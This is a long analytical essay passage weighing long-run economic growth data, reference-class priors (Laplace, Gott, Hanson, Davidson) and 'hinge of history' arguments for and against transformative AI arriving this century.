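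Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would also look gradual, especially in a world total, because it would reach different countries at different times. The start of the period was unusual too. Crops from the Americas, such as potatoes and maize, may have caused much of the population growth after 1500, and that could only happen once. (The evidence about potatoes has its own problems. Guinnane re-examined a 2011 study by Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian that used McEvedy and Jones's figures. The estimated effect was no longer statistically significant when he left out African countries whose populations came from splitting up regional totals.)

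They also disagreed about causes. Garfinkel listed many differences between farming and industrial economies, including energy sources, education, political institutions and organized research. Christiano thought a long list made a sudden change less likely, because it would require explaining why everything changed at once. Garfinkel replied that the changes may have triggered one another. In one account, growing trade raised English wages, which made labor-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them affordable to run. Garfinkel eventually considered the two patterns about equally plausible.

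Roodman mostly agreed with Christiano. His main complaint was that Garfinkel had concentrated on rejecting b = 1, when any value above 0 eventually produces an explosion. Garfinkel called this "completely valid". Roodman also objected that neither side had specified how much random variation it would allow. Without that limit, any curve fits, because you can dismiss every mismatch as noise.

Results from Roodman's own model don't entirely support smooth acceleration. When he fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years many times, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. Output was again surprisingly high in 1870 and 1913, even after he added the earlier growth to the data, and it has been surprisingly low since 1990. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past. The model is also very poor at predicting when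 output will explode. In 20 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BC, output exploded by 3000 BC in one, while in others it hadn't done so by AD 5000.

The figures before 1500 can't show whether growth accelerated smoothly over thousands of years, and those after 1500 are compatible with either pattern, so smooth acceleration is not an established fact. Roodman's projection and Karnofsky's suggestion that an explosion would continue the trend both depend on it.

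### What survives the bad data

The claim that growth rose greatly around the Industrial Revolution is much better supported, and Garfinkel says we can be confident of it. One way to check is to project modern growth backwards. From 1820 to 2001, world output grew by about 2.2% a year. If it had grown that fast since 1500, output in 1500 would have been only about $0.6 billion, enough to keep 1.5 million people alive at $400 each. Maddison puts the population of China alone at 103 million. Even growth of 1% a year from 1500 to 1820 would imply enough output in 1500 for only 72 million people worldwide. The population figures for 1500 are poor, but their errors aren't large enough to explain these gaps.

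Errors in the income estimates for 1820 make little difference either. A rival estimate that Maddison discusses puts British income per person in that year at $1,213 instead of his $1,706. An error of that size changes the annual growth rate over the 181 years to 2001 by only about 0.2 percentage points.

Historians still disagree about how suddenly growth sped up. Maddison thinks Western European income per person rose slowly from the eleventh century and had tripled by 1820, while others see centuries of stagnation followed by a take-off. In both accounts, growth since then has been far faster than before.

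Karnofsky thinks his point about the burden of proof holds whether growth accelerated smoothly or moved through separate modes. In *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, he calls the long-run data a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with smooth acceleration and says he is far from confident of it. If growth did accelerate smoothly, there was never a pattern of constant growth for transformative AI to break. If it moved through separate modes, the present one is only the latest, and another could follow.

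Karnofsky concedes that growth modes would make his case somewhat weaker. A forecaster who believes in them can point out that growth has jumped before, but has no strong reason to expect jumps at regular intervals, although Hanson has tried to extrapolate from past jumps. Karnofsky also uses the long-run data to support the theory of a feedback loop between people and ideas. Without that support, he would still have economic models in which automating research and production causes explosive growth, but he would have less evidence that the real economy works like the models.

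A skeptic could take this further, because only the industrial jump is well documented. The radiocarbon studies suggest that population surged in several regions when people took up intensive farming, and even Christiano thinks a sudden change is more plausible there than in the industrial case. But estimates of growth before farming are almost pure guesswork, so nobody can say confidently how much farming raised the world's growth rate. Garfinkel thinks that someone who accepts two past jumps should put the chance of at least one more, at some point, above 50%. Someone who accepts only the industrial jump can still reject the idea that growth never changes, but has only one case from which to judge how often it changes.

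## Which reference class should set the starting probability

Karnofsky answers the skeptic by placing the last two centuries of fast growth in a much longer history. But that history can also make another acceleration look less likely, because it includes thousands of years in which growth hardly changed. Someone who counts those years can end up with a much lower probability than someone who looks only at recent history.

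How likely is the growth rate to make another lasting jump, on the scale of the one that came with industry, in the 74 years to 2100? An eighteenth-century formula can estimate this probability from a record of past cases, but the estimate depends heavily on which record one chooses.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure you should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if you know only that it has risen every day so far. The past frequency is 100%, but three sunrises in a row are a poor reason for certainty. Laplace assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After s successes in n trials:

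chance of success on the next trial = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After three sunrises, the chance of a fourth is 4/5. After a thousand, the chance of another is 1,001/1,002.

For growth, each year is a trial and each step-up is a success. If there has been no step-up in 150 years, the chance that next year has none either is 151/152. If it has none, the chance for the following year is 152/153, and so on. The product of the 74 fractions through 2100 simplifies to 151/225, or about 67%, so the chance of at least one step-up by 2100 is about 33%.

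The same rule gives very different answers for other records:

| What one counts | Step-ups so far | Chance of another |
|---|---|---|
| Years since growth settled at about 2% | None in 150 years | 33% by 2100 |
| Years since farming began | One in 10,000 years | 1.5% by 2100 |
| Years since our species appeared | Two in 300,000 years | 0.07% by 2100 |
| Major innovations on Jones's list | None in nine innovations | 9% for the next one |

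The skeptic's baseline, 150 years of steady growth, gives by far the highest chance of a step-up by 2100. The longer records contain actual step-ups, but they add so many years without one that the probability falls about twentyfold with each longer record. Someone who used this rule and followed the advice to look further back would become more skeptical.

### How fragile these figures are

The 33% depends heavily on Laplace's starting assumption, which gives a 50% chance of a step-up in the first year. Nobody in the 1870s had reason to think a step-up was that likely. With a starting chance of 1 in 300 a year, the figure for 2100 falls to 14%, and with 1 in 1,000 it falls to 6%.

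A probability below 1% requires a starting chance of about 1 in 7,200 a year. A 150-year record can't support an estimate that low, but a 10,000-year record with a single step-up could. So a skeptic who thinks a step-up is extremely unlikely is probably relying on the longer record too.

The start date also affects the estimate. The 150-year record leaves out the industrial step-up because it begins afterward. Starting in 1750 gives one step-up in 276 years and a 38% chance of another by 2100. Starting in 1960, when the world economy stopped accelerating, gives no step-ups in 66 years and a 52% chance of one by 2100. Jones's chart of steady growth covers only the United States, whereas world growth more than doubled between the years before 1914 and the boom after 1950, then fell back. Counting that boom as a step-up gives a 55% chance.

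The 38% and the 1.5% depend on the same single event. The whole difference between them comes from some 9,700 years before 1750 in which no such event occurred, and which the rule treats as equal to modern years. That assumption is hard to believe, because a few million people without writing had far fewer chances each year to transform their economy than eight billion people with universities and laboratories do.

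The 0.07% estimate has the same problem, only worse, and it also depends on the date chosen for the start of human history. If we count two step-ups over the two million years that Hanson covers, the chance by 2100 falls to about 0.01%. The premodern data are too poor for anyone to be sure that there were exactly two.

Counting technologies avoids relying on the ancient world, but the resulting probability depends on which technologies are listed. Slides by Jones (2025) name only five innovations that failed to speed up growth, which would give a 14% chance that the next one does. A historian who listed fifty would get 2%. Adding the steam engine, which helped start the industrial step-up in growth, to the list of nine would give 17%.

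The 9% is the chance that a single technology raises growth, so it also can't be compared directly with the other figures. At a rate of nine technologies per 150 years, we should expect about four more by 2100, and the chance that at least one of them raises growth is 29%. This is close to the 33% because both figures come from the same quiet period, one by counting inventions and the other by counting years, so a skeptic can't use them as separate pieces of evidence.

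### Hanson's growth modes

For the long record to favor the forecaster, recent years have to count for more than ancient ones. Hanson achieves this by measuring history in doublings of the economy. In a version of the paper from May 2000, he fits three growth modes to estimates of world output over two million years:

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
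| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | More than 9.2 so far |

The hunting mode lasted hundreds of times longer than the farming mode, but world output doubled about the same number of times in each, growing by a factor of a few hundred. Growth also sped up by similar factors at each transition, about 250 from hunting to farming and 140 from farming to industry. Hanson assumes that the next mode will follow the same pattern. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by factors of this size gives a new doubling time of roughly one to two weeks.

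It is harder to say when this would happen. In the three-mode model, which Hanson prefers, the economy has already doubled more times in the industrial mode than in either earlier mode. If the industrial mode had lasted only as many doublings as one of the earlier modes, the next transition would have come in 1976 or 1996. Hanson also counts only the growth of each mode's own contribution while that mode dominates, which gives 2067 or 2075. A simpler model that adds up four modes gives 1963, 2032 or 2066.

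Hanson sometimes includes an even earlier mode, the growth of animal brains over 550 million years, which lasted about 16 doublings. If industry also lasts 16 doublings, the next transition comes in 2072, 2120 or 2162, depending on the method. His conclusion that a transition may come within a century reasonably summarizes the full set of dates, but they are very spread out, and two have already passed, or three with the simpler model.

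Hanson's forecasts have also changed. In June 1998, a short announcement in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) put the next transition within about 50 years, with a doubling time of between one month and four years. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson writes that the record only "weakly suggests" a transition within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. A reader of *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, complained that "within a century or so" is hardly a prediction, since most people who heard it will be dead before anyone can check.

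We can check some of the model already. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of nearly 12% a year. The model's formula weights farming and industry equally in 2020, so growth that year should have been 5% to 6%, about halfway between their rates. World output actually grew by about 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019. Hanson also tested the model on data that stopped in 1900. With that data, the model put the start of industry's dominance around 2060, 40 years later than with the full data. He concluded that the model's dates are less reliable than its growth rates.

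The similar number of doublings in the first two modes is weaker evidence than it looks. The hunting figure depends on there having been about 10,000 people two million years ago, an estimate based on genetic evidence. If there were 100,000, the hunting mode would have lasted about 5.6 doublings instead of 8.9.

### From doublings to a probability

Hanson gives dates for a transition but no probability that it will happen by 2100. *Phase transitions and AGI*, a forecaster's essay on the forum LessWrong, uses his figures to estimate one. Two past phases lasted 8.9 and 7.5 doublings, and the present one has lasted about 10. These figures suggest a roughly 10% chance per doubling that the present phase ends, with a median of about seven more doublings, or 140 years at 20 years per doubling.

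The 74 years to 2100 contain about 3.7 doublings at that speed. If each doubling has a 10% chance, the total probability by 2100 is 32%. The forecaster also has a fuller model, which treats the rate as uncertain and gives about 14% for the next two doublings. Extending that model to 3.7 doublings gives about 23%.

If time is measured in doublings, the long record suggests a chance of perhaps one in four, rather than near zero. This is a big change, but it only brings the forecaster back to roughly the probability that the skeptic's 150 years of steady growth gave at the start. The essay's forecaster still thought the dates from the estimate based on brain-sized models were "extremely optimistic". Someone who started from 14% would need evidence with a Bayes factor of about 6 to consider a new phase within two doublings an even bet.

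The result is sensitive to the distribution assumed for phase lengths. The forecaster also tried a distribution that allows occasional extremely long phases, which pushed the median much further into the future, but rejected it partly because it implied that thousands of doublings might be physically possible.

### What would justify a faster clock

Hanson offers two possible reasons for measuring time by the size of the economy. A new way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or a larger economy may simply make more attempts to discover one. Both are plausible, but neither implies that each growth mode must last about eight doublings. They are also consistent with measuring time by population, scientific effort or the number of inventions.

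The choice of how to weight past years matters far more than any refinement of Laplace's rule. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report on when AI might match human abilities, weights them in several ways. If each year counts in proportion to economic growth, the 7,000 years from 5000 BC to 1956 count as only about 220 years of the kind we have had since 1956. Weighting by population gives 168.

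There has been one industrial step-up in growth since 5000 BC. Laplace's rule gives about a 2% chance of another by 2100 if every calendar year counts equally. Weighting years by growth raises the chance to about 36%, as long as growth continues at its recent average. If growth falls to half that rate, the coming years count for less and the chance drops to 21%.

With this correction, the long view gives a slightly higher starting probability than the 150-year baseline. But the correction assumes that growth has more opportunities to speed up when it is already fast. That may well be true, but it is a large part of what the forecaster needs to show, and a single step-up in growth since 5000 BC is too little evidence to establish it.

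Roodman's smoothly accelerating curve removes the need to predict separate jumps. In his 2020 paper, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the estimated chance that this never happens is about 1 in 10^69. One can be that confident only by assuming the model is correct, and Roodman notes that the projection violates the laws of physics.

His reason for a rising rate is the feedback loop between people and ideas. This is a better justification than the similarity between two numbers of doublings, because it describes a cause. But population growth dropped out of that loop in the twentieth century, so the rate may have stopped rising.

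A commenter on *Phase transitions and AGI* asked why anyone should expect history to follow a simple mathematical pattern after only two transitions. Calling them "phases" may make farming and industry sound like the same kind of event, when they could have little in common. The forecaster replied that we can't assume present growth will continue forever either, and that any forecast needs some model. This is fair, but it shows only that both sides rely on assumptions. A forecaster whose high probability depends on a particular way of measuring time still has to argue for that choice.

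### Counting the effort spent on AI

The starting probability can also be based on how long people have been trying to build AI, rather than on economic growth. Davidson does this in the report Karnofsky draws on when he replies that AI research is still young. He calls the results *semi-informative priors* because they use some knowledge about technology in general but ignore how capable AI systems have become.

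He starts with Laplace's rule. After 64 years of research without AGI, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance in the 16 years to 2036. But in 1956 the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which is unreasonably high for such an ambitious research project.

Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a *first-trial probability*, the chance of success in the first year of serious effort. His central estimate is 1 in 300, which means a 25% chance of success within a century. The chance for each new year after n failures is then:

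1 ÷ (300 + n)

After 64 years of failure, the estimated annual chance of developing AGI has fallen only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, so those failures are weak evidence against AGI arriving soon. This method gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson concludes that anyone who gives a much lower figure must have thought, before AI research began, that AGI would probably take many hundreds of years.

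Counting trials by calendar year may be a mistake here too, because research effort has grown so quickly. The central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rises to 8% if each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers counts as a trial, and to 15% if each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system counts instead. Davidson combines the three methods and assigns a 10% probability to AGI being impossible. Karnofsky reports his central estimates as 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

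These figures address the skeptic's doubts more directly than the growth chart does, since they concern AI itself. The effort clock is also easier to defend than Hanson's, because we know that researchers were trying to build intelligent machines, and more work plausibly gives them more chances to succeed. Hanson's clock lacks this justification, because nobody in 1400 was trying to start an industrial revolution.

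But the choice of first-trial probability again depends on reference classes. Davidson considers ambitious technologies that scientific fields have set out to build. He lists 11 examples, with a median time to completion of 75 years, but he picked them from successful fields, so he allows for the missing failures. He also looks at mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, and at the very few technologies that have transformed society. From these he gets a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Moving from the low end of that range to the high end raises the estimate for 2036 from 1.5% to about 9%.

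Davidson calls these choices highly subjective and each argument for a particular number fairly weak. His more cautious and more generous inputs give probabilities from 5% to 35% by 2100. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an introduction to the method, called the method useless, arguing that AI research has no clear "first trial" with a sensible probability of success.

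This objection is right that AI research didn't proceed by annual attempts at the finished product, but it has less effect on the estimates. Davidson also tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. It gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades its estimates were within a factor of two of the original model's. The larger uncertainty comes from how hard one thought the problem was at the start.

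The start date can still matter a lot. Someone could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since civilization began, and start the count in 5000 BC. If the first-trial probability is 1 in 100, this earlier start reduces the chance of AGI by 2036 from about 9% to 0.22%. Weighting the years by economic growth raises it to 4%.

### The reference class problem

Any event belongs to many classes, and the frequency of similar events can differ between them. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. The next 74 years are part of the industrial age, the time since farming began, the whole history of our species, and the short period in which people have had computers.

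The largest reference class has the most data, which usually helps, but it covers 300,000 years of human history, nearly all of it spent foraging. The last 150 years are most like the present, but they contain no step-ups in growth, and the AI that forecasters have in mind might make the coming decades unlike them in the way that matters most. A still narrower class, limited to years in which AI could do most research, would have no completed cases to count.

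Averaging doesn't give a neutral answer either. The three calendar-year estimates, 33%, 1.5% and 0.07%, average about 12%. Adding Hanson's two million years as a fourth class lowers the average to about 9%, although you have learned nothing new about growth. You could make the average as low as you liked by adding more long records, or raise it by adding more short ones.

Davidson handles this by using several classes and giving more weight to those that seem more relevant. That is sensible, and it lets other people see where they disagree, but judging relevance requires a view of what makes growth speed up or what makes AI hard to build. A skeptic who starts at 1% and a forecaster who starts at 30% can both find a class that gives their number. To defend that number, each has to explain why the cases in the class resemble the next 74 years.

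## Whether an unusual era makes this century unusual

If Karnofsky is right about the limit set by the number of atoms in the galaxy, growth of a few percent a year must eventually end. He presents this as the start of a case that we live in a remarkable century, "not just a remarkable era". But such growth could still last until the year 9000, so the limit alone doesn't support a conclusion about the years before 2100.

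### Several world economies per atom

Karnofsky adapts the calculation from a post on Hanson's blog. He assumes growth of 2% a year, which is below the current rate for the world as a whole. After 8,200 years, the economy would have grown by a factor of:

1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

To count the atoms, he takes a high estimate of the Milky Way's mass, 4.5 trillion times that of the sun, and treats all of it as hydrogen. Hydrogen atoms are the lightest, so this gives the most generous count:

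(4.5 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^30 kg) ÷ (1.67 × 10^−27 kg) ≈ 5.4 × 10^69

That works out to about six of today's world economies for every atom. Karnofsky assumes that nobody could use atoms from outside the galaxy by then, because reaching them would require traveling far faster than light.

When growth would reach this limit depends much more on the growth rate than on the number of atoms. At 2% a year, having a thousand times as many atoms would delay the limit by only 350 years. With the original number of atoms, the limit is about 4,700 years away at 3.5% a year and 16,300 years away at 1%.

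Energy might run out sooner. Karnofsky cites a calculation in which energy use grows by 2.3% a year, or about tenfold every century. At that rate, energy use would match the sun's entire output within 1,400 years and the output of all the stars in the galaxy 1,100 years later.

### Whether growth needs atoms

Some readers objected that economic value can grow without more material. A better song or medicine can be worth more than an old one without requiring more atoms.

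In his reply, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* (2021), Karnofsky concedes that people might discover an experience so good that the market would value it at $10^85, about 10^71 times the world's current annual output. One person, made of about 10^28 atoms, could have it. But someone who valued it that highly and didn't mind risk should accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it. If as many people as there are atoms in the galaxy took this gamble, they would probably all die.

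He also supposes that the best second of someone's life was worth as much as everything the world produces in a year. He then imagines one person for every atom in the galaxy, each living a whole year of such seconds. At 2% annual growth, the economy would exceed this total in about 9,150 years. (Karnofsky's figure for the number of seconds in a year is ten times too high, but correcting it makes the date only about 116 years earlier.) After another 1,200 years, the economy would be 20 billion times larger again.

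The gamble is less convincing than it looks. The average American is more than twenty times richer than in 1870, but few Americans would accept a 95% chance of death to avoid living in 1870. Income can evidently grow much faster than how much people value the lives they lead. Karnofsky admits that his assumption about risk is "iffy", and says he means growth in whatever is really valuable about output. Measured output might therefore grow for longer than he allows.

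Karnofsky's better reply is that the calculation was "never meant to be a mathematical proof". The trend is only a couple of hundred years old, so he asks why anyone would expect it to last another 10,000. That is a good question for people who think growth can continue forever. But even if Karnofsky is right about the limit, it is still 8,200 years away, and if growth can continue forever, there is even less reason to expect it to end by 2100.

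### When steady growth might end

A limit on how long something can last is a poor guide to when it will end. For example, a 30-year-old can learn very little about their chance of dying this year from the fact that nobody lives to 150.

Suppose growth of a few percent a year is equally likely to end in any of the next 8,200 years. The chance that it ends in the 74 years to 2100 is then 74 ÷ 8,200, or about 0.9%. This is probably too low, because the assumption implies that a pattern only two centuries old is more likely than not to last another four thousand years.

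The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule that uses only how long something has already lasted. If you have no reason to think you are seeing it at a special point in its life, the fraction of its life that is already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It follows that:

chance of ending within the next t years = t ÷ (age + t)

If modern growth began in 1820, it is 206 years old. It will end by 2100 only if those 206 years make up at least 74% (206/280) of its total length. The chance of that is 26%.

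Gott's rule gives nearly the same answer as Laplace's rule of succession, and is just as sensitive to the start date. Someone who applied Gott's rule in 1900, dating the start of modern growth to 1820, would have found a 56% chance that it would end by 2000, but it continued past that date.

The atoms calculation adds little to the rule's estimate, nearly all of which comes from how young modern growth is. The rule gives modern growth only a 2.5% chance of lasting more than another 8,200 years. If the atoms calculation rules that out completely, the chance that it ends by 2100 rises from 26% to 27%.

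The era could also end in stagnation, with growth fading from 2% to 0.5% a year as populations shrink, which wouldn't transform the world. Someone who thought stagnation, explosion and collapse were equally likely endings would give explosion about a 9% chance by 2100. But neither Gott's rule nor the atoms calculation supports that split or any other.

### One of the eighty fastest centuries

Karnofsky's argument does imply that this century is unusual compared with all the others, past and future. The twentieth and twenty-first centuries have had the fastest growth so far. Because such growth can last for at most another 82 centuries or so, he thinks ours will probably turn out to be at least one of the 80 fastest-growing centuries ever. (Repeated collapses could make room for more, because the economy could grow back each time.)

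If civilization lasts for millions of years, belonging to an era of unusual economic growth distinguishes this century from most others. But dozens of future centuries could belong to the same era, and the argument from growth history gives no reason to single out this one.

The philosopher William MacAskill makes this point in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), a paper that is mostly skeptical about the importance of our time. He calls rapid growth the strongest argument that our time is unusually important. When technology advances quickly, people are more likely to come across an invention that decides the whole future. Anyone who sees even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should see at least a 10% chance that it falls within the same 10,000 years as us.

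But those 10,000 years contain 100 centuries, so the 10%, spread evenly, gives each century a 1 in 1,000 chance. MacAskill accepts that fast growth makes the present very unusual, but he doesn't think it favors this century over others in the next few millennia.

### The hinge of history

MacAskill takes the phrase "hinge of history" from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that humanity would survive its most dangerous period if it acted wisely in the next few centuries. MacAskill tests the bolder claim that people alive now are among the most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live.

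He defines influence as how much good someone can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly rather than investing them. He chose this definition to help donors decide whether to give now or later. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so someone who cares equally about all generations needs a good reason to give now.

His main argument is that the claim has a tiny prior probability. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that any one person is among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are to come, it is 1 in 100 million. Raising that to 1 in 10 would take evidence with a Bayes factor of about 10 million, whereas a randomized trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance provides a factor of about 3.

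People often believe improbable things on ordinary evidence. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, but you can believe the order you see. MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is more like finding the cards in perfect order, which should make you suspect that nobody shuffled them. Someone who concludes that they live at the most influential time ever should likewise suspect a mistake in their reasoning. His example is Li Si, a philosopher in ancient China who urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

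Karnofsky makes a similar calculation about centuries. Humans have existed for 50,000 to 5 million years, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total, so the chance that ours is the most important is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If civilization lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

He then raises the estimate by asking when people might launch a stable civilization across the galaxy. He thinks it reasonable to expect this within 100,000 years, or to give it a 10% chance within 10,000 years. Either assumption gives an average century about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that matters most for the launch.

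Karnofsky admits that 1 in 1,000 is still about 100 times lower than his own estimate of 15–30%. The gap is actually 150 to 300 times, and closing it takes evidence with a Bayes factor of about 180 to 430. The limit on growth could reduce the Bayes factor needed. If the launch were certain to happen during the present period of fast growth, and that period lasted another 82 centuries, each century would have about a 1 in 82 chance. The Bayes factor needed would then be only 14 to 35. But that evidence would still have to come from elsewhere, and the argument also depends on showing that the launch must happen while growth is fast.

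### Living very early

MacAskill's tiny probabilities assume that an enormous number of people are still to come. If so, we live unusually early in human history, whatever happens with AI.

Karnofsky starts from this idea in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*. He thinks civilization could develop the means to spread through the galaxy after a productivity explosion this century. He admits that this sounds strange but thinks the alternatives are strange too.

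Expansion might instead take 500 years, or even 100,000. On a chart of the galaxy's whole history, the gap between 2100 and either of these later dates would be less than a pixel wide, so we would still live just before the galaxy filled up. Or our descendants might never spread through the galaxy, because they die out, find space settlement impossible or choose not to do it. Karnofsky puts the total probability of these possibilities above 50%, but he would find it strange to call them overwhelmingly likely.

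MacAskill's starting probability of one in a million trillion is much less persuasive once we account for how early we live. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If a trillion trillion are still to come, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is only 1 in 10 trillion, so anyone who expects such a future already has to accept an enormous coincidence. If the million most influential people were all in this early group, each member would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of being one of them. That is still low, but it's 10 trillion times higher than MacAskill's starting probability.

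There are reasons to expect influential people to come early. Humanity can go extinct only once, and if it does, nobody later can prevent it. MacAskill adds that everyone now lives on one planet, where one person's resources are a much larger share of the total than they would be in a civilization of many star systems. He thinks this should raise the probability a lot.

But being early is also a feature of a whole era. On a chart where 100,000 years take up less than a pixel, this century is indistinguishable from any of the next thousand centuries. Karnofsky concedes that the slower timetable "doesn't have the same urgency for our generation in particular".

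### Mogensen's reply

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill addresses a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought the present was decisive partly because humanity might not survive it, whereas MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that humanity survives and has a vast future.

Let N be the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or will live in the future. Mogensen shows that when survival is uncertain, you have to calculate 1/N for each possible future and then average the results. Dividing 1 by the average value of N can give a completely different answer.

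For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last and a 90% chance that a trillion trillion people follow. Dividing 1 by the average gives about one in a million trillion. But the short future alone contributes:

0.10 × (1 million ÷ 7.7 billion) ≈ 1 in 77,000

This is about 13 orders of magnitude higher. The effect is even larger if you count centuries instead of people. If there is a 10% chance that no centuries follow this one, there is at least a 10% chance that no later century will be more important.

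Mogensen is right about the mathematics, but nearly all the extra probability comes from futures in which humanity dies out. His reply therefore supports the view that we live in a dangerous time more than the view that we will soon fill the galaxy. It also makes the starting probability depend heavily on the risk of extinction, which we can't estimate by counting centuries.

MacAskill also argues that people have become more influential as knowledge has grown. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that straw could produce mice, and would have done more good by leaving money to us than by spending it. Knowledge is still growing, so MacAskill expects future people to be more influential than we are. Mogensen answers that the benefits of investing may have risen as fast as those of spending, in which case the trend gives no reason to wait. He also finds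 it unclear what counts as investing, since MacAskill includes time spent recruiting other altruists but seems to treat changing a society's values as direct spending.

This last dispute has little bearing on forecasts of AI, because transformative AI could arrive in a century when donors could do almost nothing to influence it.

### Why people find themselves in unusual eras

The writer Freddie deBoer, in *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), argues more simply that we should presume our time isn't special. If human history lasts 300,000 years, a life of 100 years covers only about 0.03% of it (he mistakenly writes 0.33%). He thinks people are naturally biased towards believing their own time is important, and he lists several who he thinks have given in to this bias, including Scott Alexander.

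In his reply, *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (2024), Alexander agrees that the calculation works for asteroids, which are about equally likely to strike in any year. But people cause nuclear crises and inventions, and people are not spread evenly across history. About 7% of all the humans who have ever lived are alive today.

The years since 1820 make up only about 0.07% of the 300,000 years of human history, but the share of everyone born so far who lived in those years is at least 100 times larger. Output and population grew together for most of history, so eras of fast growth tend to have a lot of people in them, and it isn't very surprising to find yourself in one.

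This is a good answer to the suspicion that our era is too unusual to be real. It helps less in choosing between centuries, because the twenty-second century could have as many people as the twenty-first.

Alexander also tries counting technological and economic progress instead of people. World output has roughly tripled in deBoer's lifetime, which Alexander estimates is 20% of all growth on a logarithmic scale. After also looking at productivity, he settles on a 15% chance that the most important advance so far falls within one lifetime. Because there have been two changes of this size, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, he doubles this to a 30% chance of another such change in a lifetime.

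The 20% depends on the date chosen as the start of history. By Maddison's and Roodman's estimates, a tripling is about a sixth of the logarithmic growth since AD 1, but only a tenth of the growth since 10,000 BC. Alexander also measures time by growth, as Hanson does, so his 30% is not a separate reason to expect a transformation.

### Transformative AI and the most important century

In a forum discussion of Karnofsky's burden-of-proof essay, a commenter complained that he tended to confuse the claim that transformative AI will arrive this century with the claim that this will be the most important century of all.

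Suppose that ten changes as large as the Industrial Revolution still lie ahead, each in a different century and all equally important. If AI has a two-thirds chance of causing one of them by 2100, the chance that this century is the most important is only about 7%, but people would still have almost the same reasons to prepare for AI.

Karnofsky agreed that the claims differ, and his essay gives them separate probabilities. But he thinks AI could speed up history so much that many centuries' worth of events would happen in this one. The atoms calculation helps explain why, since it leaves room for only about 234 more doublings of the economy. At 2% growth a year, these would take 8,200 years, but an economy that doubled every month would complete them in 20 years. If AI caused growth like that before 2100, most of the growth that will ever happen could happen this century. This depends on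 AI causing extreme growth, far faster than the definition of transformative AI requires.

The distinction also affects how much evidence a forecaster needs. MacAskill points out that if superintelligence would decide the whole future, as Bostrom suggests, then anyone who can't believe that we live at the hinge of history must doubt that superintelligence is coming soon. The more decisive a forecaster expects AI to be, the more MacAskill's low starting probability counts against the forecast. But that probability, 1 in 1,000, is for living at the hinge of history, so it doesn't apply to a forecast of another industrial revolution.

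MacAskill has since become much less skeptical. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He had informally compared people who extrapolate broad trends with people who reason about the details of a particular case, and he thought the second group had done better on Covid, solar power and AI. He also argued that the next five to ten years could be special because investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one. That can happen only once, and he expects unusually fast progress while it does. This argument is about a particular decade, and it would work just as well if the world economy had always grown by 2% a year.

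## Why unusual growth does not point to AI in particular

A chart of world output can show that growth sped up enormously after 1800, but not which technology might speed it up next, so getting from the chart to AI takes another argument. Henry Adams studied a similar curve in 1904 and expected a future of unlimited power, a natural guess because he had been plotting coal and steamships. A geneticist who looks at Karnofsky's chart might think of bioengineered geniuses instead.

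### Two probabilities instead of one

The forecast that AI will speed up growth by 2100 has two parts: growth accelerates again, and AI is the main cause. So:

chance of an AI-driven acceleration = chance of an acceleration × chance that AI is the cause if there is one

Suppose there is a 20% chance of another acceleration by 2100, which is within the range of estimates from the different reference classes. If there is a 30% chance that AI would be the cause, the chance of an acceleration caused by AI is 6%. At 60% it is 12%, and at 90% it is 18%. The highest estimate is three times the lowest, and data on past output can't help anyone choose between them.

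In practice, people don't estimate the two parts separately. Someone who becomes convinced that AI will soon do most research will raise both estimates. Davidson's 30% for explosive growth, for example, came almost entirely from his beliefs about AI.

### Transformation without a surge in growth

AI might also transform the world while measured growth stays about the same, because a change as large as the Industrial Revolution could occur in something other than output.

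Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) raises the possibility that AI-based research will give the average person now alive several more decades of healthy life, and that this will matter more to people than extra output. GDP includes what patients pay for a cancer drug, but not what the additional years are worth to them.

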